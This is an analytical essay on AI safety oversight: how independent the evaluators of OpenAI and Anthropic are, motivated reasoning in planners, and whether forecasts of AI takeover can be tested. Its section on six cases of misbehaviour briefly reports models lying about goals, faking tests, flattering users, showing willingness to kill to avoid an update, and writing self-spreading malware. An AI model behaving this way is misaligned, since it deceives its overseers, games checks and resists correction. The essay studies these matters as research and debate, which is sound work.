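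In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post describing the results (METR, 2026), which METR disclosed at the top of the post. Readers therefore knew that OpenAI could have blocked a criticism, but not whether it had.

OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their terms that autumn, after promising stronger outside assessment in a White House accord. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. One of Anthropic's conditions for independence is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian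 news report, adds that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk team uses, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

Altman had promised similar access at OpenAI in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad the pilot was happening, since nobody had forced OpenAI to run it, but agreed that it fell short of the pledge.

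Both pilots have fairly tight time limits. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception.

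The companies' control over what evaluators publish differs in a few important ways:

| Evaluation | What the company controls | What the evaluator can disclose |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | Approval of the whole post | That the post needed approval |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data; no veto | What kind of material Anthropic removed, and whether the removal was justified |
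| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |

Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research also can't publish what OpenAI staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. OpenAI has a fair reason for this rule, since one employee may be mistaken about another team's work. But the rule also means that an employee's private doubts may never reach the public without her employer's agreement. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which should discourage unreasonable refusals.

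The contracts can't settle whether other commercial ties affect an assessor's independence. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, studies the inner workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal could be a sign of independence, but the possibility of another offer also gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

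### METR's review of Anthropic

A METR review from October 2026 gives some evidence of how a critic behaves under these conditions. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models (roughly, their pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but for a different reason. It attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This matters for planning because those limits are likely to disappear as models improve.

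METR also called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar gap between private and public claims. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, it put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR could make this criticism only because it had access to the private report, but its readers still had to take much of the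 evidence on trust.

A reviewer who only wanted to please Anthropic probably wouldn't have written, as METR did, that the company's safeguards deserved little of the credit for the low risk. But METR did endorse the headline conclusion that the risk was low, which would have reassured people who read only headlines. METR may have endorsed that conclusion because it was right. Nobody can tell from one review whether METR would have said just as clearly in public that the risk was high.

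*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside, and that Anthropic could take away any power METR has over it. The ties are documented, but the claim that they soften METR's conclusions is an inference, and the October review is some evidence against it. The concern about revocable access is harder to dismiss, because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a regulator can keep an examiner in a bank that wants her gone.

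### Loyalty to a movement or a funder

A critic who has no employer to please may still depend on a community. Morris quotes the economist Glenn Loury on how such a community enforces its views. The people most faithful to its values also tend to care most about staying in good standing. Once everyone knows that voicing an offensive opinion damages a person's standing, mostly the less faithful will do it, so anyone who does looks disloyal. Among people who worry about AI disasters, a researcher who argues that a popular treaty would do harm may look like a friend of the industry. An engineer who supports the same treaty may look like a fearmonger to peers who want faster development. Both may keep quiet even though nobody has threatened them.

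In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over *Democratising Risk*, their critique of how researchers study threats to humanity's survival. They said people had disagreed over whether they should publish it. Senior scholars told them privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could make it impossible to get money from the movement's funders. Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether this fear was justified.

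Their account is evidence that researchers feared the funders, but not that any funder punished a critic. Some funders paid for criticism through prize contests in 2022 and 2023, although a public contest may not reassure someone whose future salary depends on a private grant decision. Researchers who fear a penalty can keep quiet for years without finding out whether it exists, because funders can't respond to critiques they never receive.

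Prendergast's model suggests a partial remedy for both funders and employers. A funder that wants to know whether its AI strategy will work could ask its grantees for separate written assessments before announcing its own view, so that they have less to echo. This would help little in a field where the main funders and company leaders have already published their opinions. Those funders and leaders would probably learn more from people who don't expect to need their money.

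## How do planners come to believe their own defences?

A planner may sincerely defend a weak plan even when no employer or funder is pressing her to. Someone who spends months arguing that a pause on AI training would hold may well become surer of it, partly because of the arguing. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, or reasoning steered by the conclusion the reasoner wants to reach.

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed decades of experiments and concluded that people who want to believe something try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and believe it only if they can find enough support. The bias enters as they search their memories for supporting facts without noticing how much they leave out.

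In one experiment that Kunda describes, researchers led some students to think that introverts do better academically and others to think that extraverts do. The first group rated themselves as less extraverted than the second did, but still as extraverts, which most of them were. In another experiment, heavy caffeine users who read that caffeine causes disease were less persuaded than light users and thought the research methods were less sound, but they could still tell the stronger parts of the study from the weaker ones.

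A known outcome is among the hardest facts to fit into a justification. If a pause collapses after two years, its planner has to explain why, though she may find an excuse. If no government ever tries the pause, she only has to answer other people's arguments, and a clever person can nearly always do that. Vague goals make her plan even easier to defend. Kunda cites research in which people were more likely to call themselves above average on traits with many possible meanings, such as sensitivity, and less likely to do so when researchers supplied a specific definition. A planner who promises to make AI development "safer" can similarly settle on whichever meaning her plan satisfies.

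People reason more carefully when they expect to justify their judgments to others, but in experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, this happened only if they knew about the requirement before they saw the evidence. A planner who learns about an outside review after finishing her plan may just prepare a better defence.

Kunda acknowledges that the results of many of these studies could have another explanation. People with different motives often held different beliefs to begin with, and a planner may defend her plan because she had good reasons to choose it. To find out whether arguing for a position changes what people believe, researchers have to assign the positions at random.

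### Debaters assigned to a side

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied four international debating competitions. Organisers randomly assigned teams to argue for or against a motion, such as one regretting the EU's introduction of free movement. Debaters then had 15 minutes to prepare, without doing any research. The researchers surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at the start of each tournament, after each preparation period and after each hour-long debate.

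The researchers chose factual statements that would help one side of a motion and asked debaters how likely each was to be true. For the free-movement motion, one statement was that more than 35% of UK respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in Europe's passport-free zone. Debaters also estimated the chance that teams on a given side would win most of the other debates on the same motion. This estimate excluded their own debate so that confidence in their own speaking skills would not affect it. A scoring rule based on squared error, like the Brier score, rewarded accuracy on both questions. Debaters also divided money between a neutral charity and one whose cause suited one side of the motion.

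Before the debaters knew which side they would argue, the two groups held the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, each group was more inclined to believe facts that favoured its side. The table shows the gap between the groups.

| Measure | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in helpful facts | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 percentage points |
| Confidence in the side's case (online events only) | 6.9 percentage points | 7.9 percentage points |
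| Donations, on a nine-step scale | 0.1 steps | 0.2 steps |

The debate didn't bring the two sides' views back together. None of the changes between the columns was large enough to rule out chance, although the study could have missed a modest one. The debaters had listened to each other, since the number of arguments they could list for the opposing side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. When Schwardmann and colleagues repeated the factual questions on the second day of the online tournaments, the gap was still about 80% as large as it had been just after the debates.

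Debaters with more years of practice had less than half the gap in factual beliefs (about 4 points, against 10 for less experienced debaters), but their gap in confidence was no smaller. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. The debaters didn't correct for the bias even though people in the debating world knew about it. The tournaments' adjudicators, experienced debaters themselves, predicted its size quite well.

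These effects are modest. A 7-point gap means each side moved by only 3 or 4 points, and the average effect was about a fifth of that found in comparable laboratory experiments. But the debaters were defending positions they hadn't chosen and would soon drop. A planner may defend the same plan for years with her name on it, so I expect her beliefs to shift further, though the study can't confirm that.

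Critics go through the same process. Debaters who had to oppose a motion shifted their views about as far as those who had to propose it. A critic who writes that rival states will not honour a pause, and then defends that claim on panels for a year, has as much reason as the planner to grow surer of her side.

### Learning the role after reading the case

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, trace many failed negotiations to this kind of bias. In an experiment they ran with two colleagues, pairs of people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas road accident. One played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. They had 30 minutes to agree on a payment and lost money to legal fees as time passed. If they failed, they had to accept what a real judge had awarded after reading the same pages. Before negotiating, each guessed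 the judge's award, which was $30,560, and could earn a bonus for being close.

Among pairs who learned their roles before reading the testimony, the motorcyclist's guess was on average about $18,600 higher than the driver's, and 28% failed to settle. Among pairs who learned their roles only after reading, the guesses differed by about $6,900, and 6% failed to settle. The reasoning behind the design, as Autor (2006) gives it in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, is that it is easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found largely similar results.

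A planner nearly always learns her role before she reads the evidence. Someone who joins an AI company to work on its safety plan will read next year's evidence as one of the plan's defenders. The company could ask a few people to read the evidence and write down their estimates before telling them which plan they will work on.

Babcock and Loewenstein also studied real pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side tended to choose comparison districts whose salaries supported its own case, though some of this may have been tactical. People arguing about an AI treaty also have to choose comparisons. A planner may think of the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests while her critic thinks of the naval treaties that broke down in the 1930s, and each may sincerely believe that hers is the obvious parallel.

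Professional advice doesn't seem to remove the problem. In *Let's Not Make a Deal*, Kiser, Asher and McShane examined 2,054 real lawsuits that failed to settle. According to Advocate Magazine's *Predictably irrational*, more than 60% of the plaintiffs would have done better to accept the last offer, and their average loss was over $40,000. People whose cases fail to settle are probably unusually optimistic, so the figure would be lower for lawsuits in general.

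In a laboratory experiment reported in *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the accident case to 98 business students and asked half of the pairs to list the weaknesses of their own side before negotiating. Of these pairs, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others, and the exercise reduced the gap between the two sides' guesses from about $21,800 to $4,700. In earlier work, warning people about the bias had no effect, because they expected it in their opponents and thought they were immune. Babcock and colleagues also doubted that litigants would learn from experience, because they would have to lose in court many times and would probably blame the judges.

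A planner could write the same kind of list in an afternoon. But unlike the students, who had no hostile readers, she may expect critics to quote her list, which would give her a reason to keep it short.

### Railways, bridges and roads

Planners of large construction projects also want approval, but the projects' costs and traffic can eventually be counted. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl (2002) compared the final costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates used when deciding to build them. Almost nine in ten cost more than estimated. After adjusting for inflation, the average overrun was 28% overall, 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. The estimates had not improved in 70 years.

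The same researchers studied traffic forecasts in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005). New rail lines typically attracted about half the passengers planners had forecast. Half of the road forecasts were off by more than 20%, but on average, traffic on new roads was slightly higher than forecast.

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues concluded that planners and promoters had deliberately misrepresented costs to get projects approved. They argued that honest mistakes should include both overestimates and underestimates and should shrink with experience, but the errors they found did neither. Interviews by Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, support this conclusion. Planners and consultants told him they had altered forecasts to satisfy their superiors.

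Daniel Kahneman and the strategy researcher Dan Lovallo put more weight on honest optimism. In their account, planners focus on the details of their own project and neglect how similar projects turned out. The lack of improvement over 70 years counts against simple error, but less against motivated reasoning, because people have little reason to correct a mistake that gets their projects built. A promoter may also have moved on by the time the railway opens. The costs could be counted, but if nobody held the forecaster accountable for them, she got no useful feedback.

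In *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (2013), Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau showed that overruns can appear even if every estimate is honest and unbiased. Suppose a government can build any of five railway lines, each of which would actually cost $1 billion. If honest estimates are typically off by $200 million in either direction, the lowest of the five will average about $770 million. A government that chooses that line will pay about 30% more than it expected.

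This explanation applies only where estimates affect which projects get built. It also fits the road data imperfectly, since choosing projects by their forecasts should favour roads with inflated traffic forecasts as well as low cost estimates. All three causes probably contribute, but researchers can't tell from the overruns alone how much each one matters. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) also dispute the size of the problem, partly because overruns look smaller when measured from the later contract price.

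Anyone choosing between AI plans should worry about the selection effect. A funder who picks the most promising of 20 proposals will probably be disappointed, even if all 20 planners were honest. Similarly, if an editor publishes the most alarming of 20 critiques of a plan, that critique probably overstates the danger.

### When advocacy helps

A committed defender can still be useful. She may know why the plan includes a particular clause and which objections it was meant to answer, and she may keep working on a good idea after a neutral reader would have given up. Conviction may also make her more persuasive. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side scored slightly higher, though the evidence was weak. But her detailed knowledge also gives her more material for defending the plan, and it can increase her bias. *Egocentric Interpretations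 of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that negotiators' ideas of a fair deal became more self-serving when they had more background information.

Two opposed advocates may be better at finding evidence than one neutral investigator. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (1999) explain why in *Advocates*, using an economic model in which investigators' rewards depend on the final decision. Suppose officials ask one neutral person to look for evidence for and against a proposed treaty. If she finds strong evidence on both sides, it cancels out and the officials leave things as they are. They would do the same if she hadn't looked and had found nothing, so they can't reward her work without also rewarding idleness. If one investigator gains when the officials adopt the treaty and another gains when they reject it, both have a reason to search.

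An experiment by Allan Lind, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker (1973) gives this some support. Law students acting for one side searched harder than neutral investigators when the early evidence went against their client. But the extra effort made the weaker case look stronger than it was.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, set out conditions under which competing advocates bring out the truth even if the judge is unsophisticated. The judge must be able to verify whatever the advocates present, so that they can hide facts but can't fake them. The advocates' interests must also be opposed enough that whenever one wants to hide an important fact, another knows it and gains by revealing it. The advocates don't have to change their minds, so the debaters' failure to converge doesn't undermine the result.

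When a planner and a critic argue about a pause, the officials listening could check whether satellites can spot a large data centre, how often inspectors caught cheating under earlier treaties, and whether the critic has described the plan correctly. On these questions, a committed planner and a committed critic will probably tell the officials more than a neutral report would. But the officials can't check whether a rival government would choose to cheat in the sixth year of a pause. On that question, more advocacy gives them more arguments but no way to choose between them, and they may follow whoever sounds surer.

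Opposed advocates can also leave out the same evidence. If the planner wants a treaty and the critic wants a stricter one, neither gains by bringing up evidence that no treaty is needed. If both work for AI companies, neither may want to mention evidence that the companies should stop. The officials would need a third advocate who benefits from raising such evidence.

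## Can predictions of AI catastrophe be tested in advance?

The hardest strategic claim to check is that advanced AI will kill everyone. If it is true, nobody will be left to confirm it afterward, so any test must use earlier AI systems that are too weak to kill everyone. Critics and defenders of the claim disagree about whether such a test exists.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, and that training gives a system drives nobody chose. In their view, these drives mostly make the system helpful while it is weak. Once it can outthink and overpower people, they expect the same drives to lead to outcomes that humans don't survive. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore reject any plan that involves building superintelligence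 (AI far more capable than any person) with anything like current methods, and want an international treaty to prevent it.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no way to find out whether they are wrong. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count strongly against it. Barnett and colleagues ask only for predictions about systems that precede a hostile superintelligence, and they call a theory of AI training that makes no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable".

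Barnett and colleagues also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares fit new evidence to their theory afterwards. According to the essay, the two did not foresee today's language models or predict that systems this capable would be so easy to make friendly, but they have always maintained that their theory was compatible with whatever happened. Barnett and colleagues don't claim to know whether the two reinterpret their old claims or those claims were always too vague to contradict.

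Part of the dispute is about whether useful tests are possible. Engineers made cars and planes safer by releasing successive versions and fixing what went wrong, and Barnett and colleagues think the same method is working for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that safety methods tested on systems too weak to kill everyone must then work, on the first try, on a system that could. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line is so sharp. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can still notice and correct problems.

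### Six cases of misbehaviour

*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* book's website, lists six cases as evidence of strange drives. According to the page, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, faked legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware. In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine out of ten models from several companies showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks by faking tests. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler", and an update made ChatGPT extremely flattering. In the remaining case, chatbots fed users' delusions, sometimes to the point of psychosis or suicide.

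The website argues that these cases are just what its "alien drives" theory predicts, and that they are hard to reconcile with the idea that making AI nice is easy. Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list is recognisably human, since Hitler was a person, and that such behaviour is rare. They conclude that the list instead supports a theory of human-like drives.

In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply, S.K. argues that Grok's behaviour was stranger than it looks. Grok was apparently following an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, but hardly any human employee would respond to such an instruction by posing as Hitler. S.K. adds that even an AI with human drives might be no easier to make safe than it would have been to stop Germans from embracing Nazism.

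Both sides accept that the six things happened but disagree about whether to call them alien, and nobody wrote down beforehand which kinds of misbehaviour would count as alien and which as human. The failures also aren't specific to MIRI's theory. A commenter on a repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues points to a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a program for steering a simulated bicycle towards a target but forgot to penalise it for steering away, so it learned to ride in circles. Researchers therefore knew before MIRI existed that a system may learn to collect rewards without doing what its designers wanted.

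Soares had answered part of the charge a month before the essay appeared. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), the interviewer suggested that the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-5 was a reason for hope. Soares replied that both theories predict friendly chatbots. He compared the chatbots to prehistoric humans, who had plenty of children. An observer could have concluded that humans cared about having descendants, or that they cared about other things that happened to produce descendants. Only the invention of birth control showed which explanation was right. Soares said people should likewise look at cases where the two theories of AI predict different things, and he thinks the odd failures give some support to his theory.

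This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that polite chatbots refute the book. But the website also calls language models "noisy sources of evidence", because companies trained them to imitate people and seem friendly, and it warns that lessons from them may not carry over to superintelligence. That caution applies to bad behaviour as much as to kind behaviour, since a model that has learned to imitate people may also imitate blackmailers. One sceptical reader doubted that Yudkowsky and Soares would have changed their minds if none of the six cases had happened. If that's right, the cases illustrate the theory but don't test it.

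### Should a theory of doom make earlier predictions?

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argued the general point in an online exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign away his right to criticise the company. According to 1a3orn, MIRI puts the chance of doom above 99% because of a deep insight into the nature of intelligence, yet makes no unusual predictions about what will happen first. An insight that supports 99% should support some other confident predictions too. An astronomer who announces that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also tell people where to look for it in the sky. And some of MIRI's early claims look wrong to 1a3orn, such as an emphasis on clever algorithms over computing power. (Kokotajlo replied that better algorithms account for about half of the progress, and that MIRI never said computing power was unimportant.)

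Kokotajlo compared the pessimists to someone who warns a dog in a burning room that the fire will grow, the room will get hotter and the dog will die. Her predictions about the fire are coming true, which counts against people who say it will go out. But people who think the dog will somehow survive also expect the fire to grow, so nobody can yet test her view against theirs. Kokotajlo concluded that a theory is falsifiable only relative to a rival. If two theories predict the same events until the end, the optimistic one is just as untested as the pessimistic one.

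He was frustrated by how the debate had shifted. In his account, MIRI said human-level AI was coming and would kill everyone, while nearly everyone else said it wasn't coming. As evidence accumulated, the others accepted that it was, but then dismissed the rest of MIRI's claim as unfalsifiable.

Another participant objected that falsifiability isn't symmetric. If one person says that Jesus will return and another says that he won't, his return tomorrow would refute the second claim, but his absence tomorrow would not refute the first. The same is true of "AI will one day kill everyone" and "AI never will". This participant also looked back at MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, and thought that several of its claims about what AI could do had aged well, including that it could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. But a claim that AI *can* do something has no deadline,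 so no number of failures would have refuted it.

Kokotajlo answered that anyone who expects Jesus to return should give some small probability to his returning tomorrow, so each day he does not return is slight evidence against the belief. Evidence can therefore count against a prediction with no date, but how much it counts depends on how much of the probability was on the days that have passed. If a pessimist never says when she expects the catastrophe, other people cannot tell how much a year without catastrophe should count against her prediction.

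Yudkowsky has defended the lack of earlier predictions by arguing that it can be easier to predict where something will end up than how it will get there. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, though nobody can say exactly when. A person who can't foresee a single move by a strong chess program can still be sure of losing to it. Critics reply that physicists have measured half-lives and that players have lost many games to chess programs, whereas nobody has seen what happens after someone builds a superintelligence. Climate scientists can forecast 2100 better than they can forecast the weather in two months, but their models also give forecasts for 2040 and 2070.

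### How much an expected observation proves

Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to the pessimists' theory and an 80% chance to a rival theory, in which AI has human-like faults that companies gradually fix. She wants to know whether next year's models will be mostly helpful but sometimes misbehave badly. There is a 90% chance of this under the pessimists' theory and an 80% chance under the rival. If it happens, her belief in the pessimists' theory becomes

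0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 22%

Events went as the pessimists expected, but this gives the reader hardly any more reason to believe them. She would need 12 independent observations like this one to raise her belief to 50%. The six cases on the book's website are not independent, since they come from similar systems trained by similar methods. If the models had not misbehaved, her belief would have fallen to about 11%, so the pessimists were taking some risk.

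How much misbehaviour supports the theory depends heavily on which rival it is compared with. If the rival is that it's easy to make AI nice, serious misbehaviour might have only a 20% chance under it, and the same observation would raise the reader's belief in the theory from 20% to 53%. This helps explain why the two sides see the six cases so differently. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their theory with the companies' optimism, while Barnett and colleagues compare it with a theory that also predicts misbehaviour.

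Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, that Sable, the fictional AI that takes over the world, can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the time it finishes training. If a real AI could do the same and no takeover followed, that would be only slight evidence against the story as written. Both sides expected AI to become good at mathematics, and the story is meant to make the danger vivid, not to claim that any AI good enough at mathematics will escape.

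### Untested, false and overconfident

A claim that nobody can test yet may still be true. If nobody can test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, nobody can test whether it would spare them either, and one of those claims must be right. So the lack of a test is not evidence that a prediction of catastrophe is false, but it makes extreme confidence harder to justify.

Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once gave a *New York Times* columnist a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. A reader would need evidence about 800 times as likely under the pessimists' theory as under its rival to move from 20% to 99.5%. That would take 57 independent observations like the one in the example, so most of Yudkowsky's confidence must come from theoretical arguments.

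Theoretical arguments can justify confidence, but less easily when they depend on several uncertain steps. Kraus identifies three open questions: how hard it is to give a superintelligence safe goals, whether one with bad goals would defeat humanity, and what people will do before anyone builds one. If a reader gives the pessimistic answer to each question an 80% chance, assuming the pessimists are right about the earlier ones, the chance that they are right about all three is 0.8³, or about 51%. To reach 99.5%, the reader would need to be about 99.8% sure of each answer.

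Kraus also thinks it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory. Arguing Yudkowsky down from a 99.5% chance of catastrophe to 20% would correct a large overstatement, but it would not show that building superintelligence is a good plan. S.K. points out that an 80% chance of utopia would not justify a 20% chance of genocide.

### Bets on the end of the world

Economists often suggest that people who disagree about the future should bet. But a pessimist has no reason to accept an ordinary bet on extinction, however sure she is, because she would be dead before she could collect her winnings and would have to pay if she lost.

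The solution is for the optimist to pay first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky must give him $200, adjusted for inflation. Yudkowsky can spend the $100 in the meantime, so he benefits from the bet even if he is right.

If money in hand could earn nothing, Yudkowsky would break even at a 50% chance of doom, since he would then have an even chance of repaying double. But $100 can grow in 13 years. If the optimist gets back *k* times the original payment after *T* years, and money grows at a rate *r* above inflation, the pessimist breaks even when

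probability of doom = 1 − (1 + *r*)^*T* / *k*

Caplan's bet is close to a loan at 5.5% interest that the borrower doesn't have to repay if the world ends. If the borrower can earn 2% a year on the money, the bet breaks even at about a 35% probability of doom. At 5%, roughly the long-run return on global stocks, it breaks even at only about 6%. Taking the bet is therefore weak evidence that someone thinks doom is likely. Yudkowsky's stated beliefs were much more pessimistic than the bet required.

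Commenters on the repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues ran into another difficulty when they tried to arrange a similar bet. One of them thinks the chance of human extinction this century is much lower than 1%, but his terms depended much more on whether he could trust a stranger to pay. He considered paying $1,000 in 2026 and getting the money back with winnings by 2035. He expected each dollar to grow to $1.92 by then if he invested it instead. He also saw a 25% chance that the other person would fail to pay for reasons unrelated to AI, so he needed at least 1.92 / 0.75 = $2.56 back for each dollar.

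The other commenter said that money would lose its value to him after a radical change in AI, whether everyone died or everyone became rich. He might therefore accept the same bet because he expected abundance, so his acceptance would be weak evidence of how likely he thought extinction was. The two discussed linking the repayment to a global stock fund but put off settling the numbers.

Bets give both sides a date and a reason to define their terms. But if the world is still here in 2030 and Caplan collects his $200, that won't show the danger was small, because someone who thought there was a 40% chance of doom by then would also have expected to survive.

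### Two months of looking for a test

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions that would bring people worried about AI and sceptics closer together before any catastrophe. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, they recruited 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks in spring 2023 reading, forecasting and talking on video calls. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31.

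The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover. Over the course of the project, the median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The discussion accounted for little of even this small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

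Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. So the participants searched for cruxes, mostly questions that would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown without human help. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how far each side expected to move after learning the answer. For a typical pair of opponents, learning it would shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

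In one example from the report, a sceptic puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance that some warning sign will appear by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 3.4%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 0.4%. The sign would more than triple her estimate but leave it far below her opponents' 20%. The two groups also tended to care about different questions. The worried participants' best cruxes were about progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

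Rosenberg and colleagues had hoped to find better cruxes and invited readers to suggest some, but they point out that if one question could be expected to remove most of a large disagreement, the participants would already disagree less. Some of the disagreement came from starting assumptions that no event before 2030 is likely to overturn. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried participants from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

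The groups were much closer about the long run. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried a 40% chance, to a wider set of disasters that included huge falls in population or well-being. But the worried expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450. This disagreement about timing is easier to test than one about whether the change will happen at all, at least if the early date turns out to be wrong.

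One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Being swayed by peers can be sensible, because a trusted colleague may have seen new evidence. But people who depend on each other's judgment may all wait for someone else to change their mind first.

### Warnings with a date

Some pessimists give dates. Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, had warned an audience in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By late 2029, people should be able to compare this warning with what happened. But Christiano did not give a number in that sentence for how high the risk was, and people could disagree about whether a partial loss of control was a takeover.

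The missing number makes a large difference. Suppose a listener thinks Christiano's view and a rival view that puts the risk at 1% are equally likely to be right. The table shows how likely she should consider each view after three years without a takeover, for different values of "high".

| Meaning of "high risk" | Her belief in Christiano's view after three quiet years | His Brier score on this forecast |
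|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 0.01 |
| 30% | 41% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 29% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 9% | 0.81 |

Survival would be strong evidence against Christiano if he meant 90%, but only mild evidence if he meant 30%, in which case mocking him would be a mistake. Pessimists can therefore protect their reputations by calling the risk "high" and saying afterwards that they meant 30%, while optimists can treat every such warning as a 90% forecast.

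Survival also wouldn't show why nothing happened. Governments might have halted training because of warnings like Christiano's, or AI might still lack the ability to take over, which is the reason METR gave for the low risk from Anthropic's models. In either case, survival would be little evidence about a later, more capable system that nobody had stopped.

Forecasts of extinction are also hard to test because people can score them only if extinction hasn't happened. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives extinction a 10% chance each decade will therefore have a record made up entirely of false alarms. Forecasts of AI takeover are a little easier to score because people might survive a takeover.

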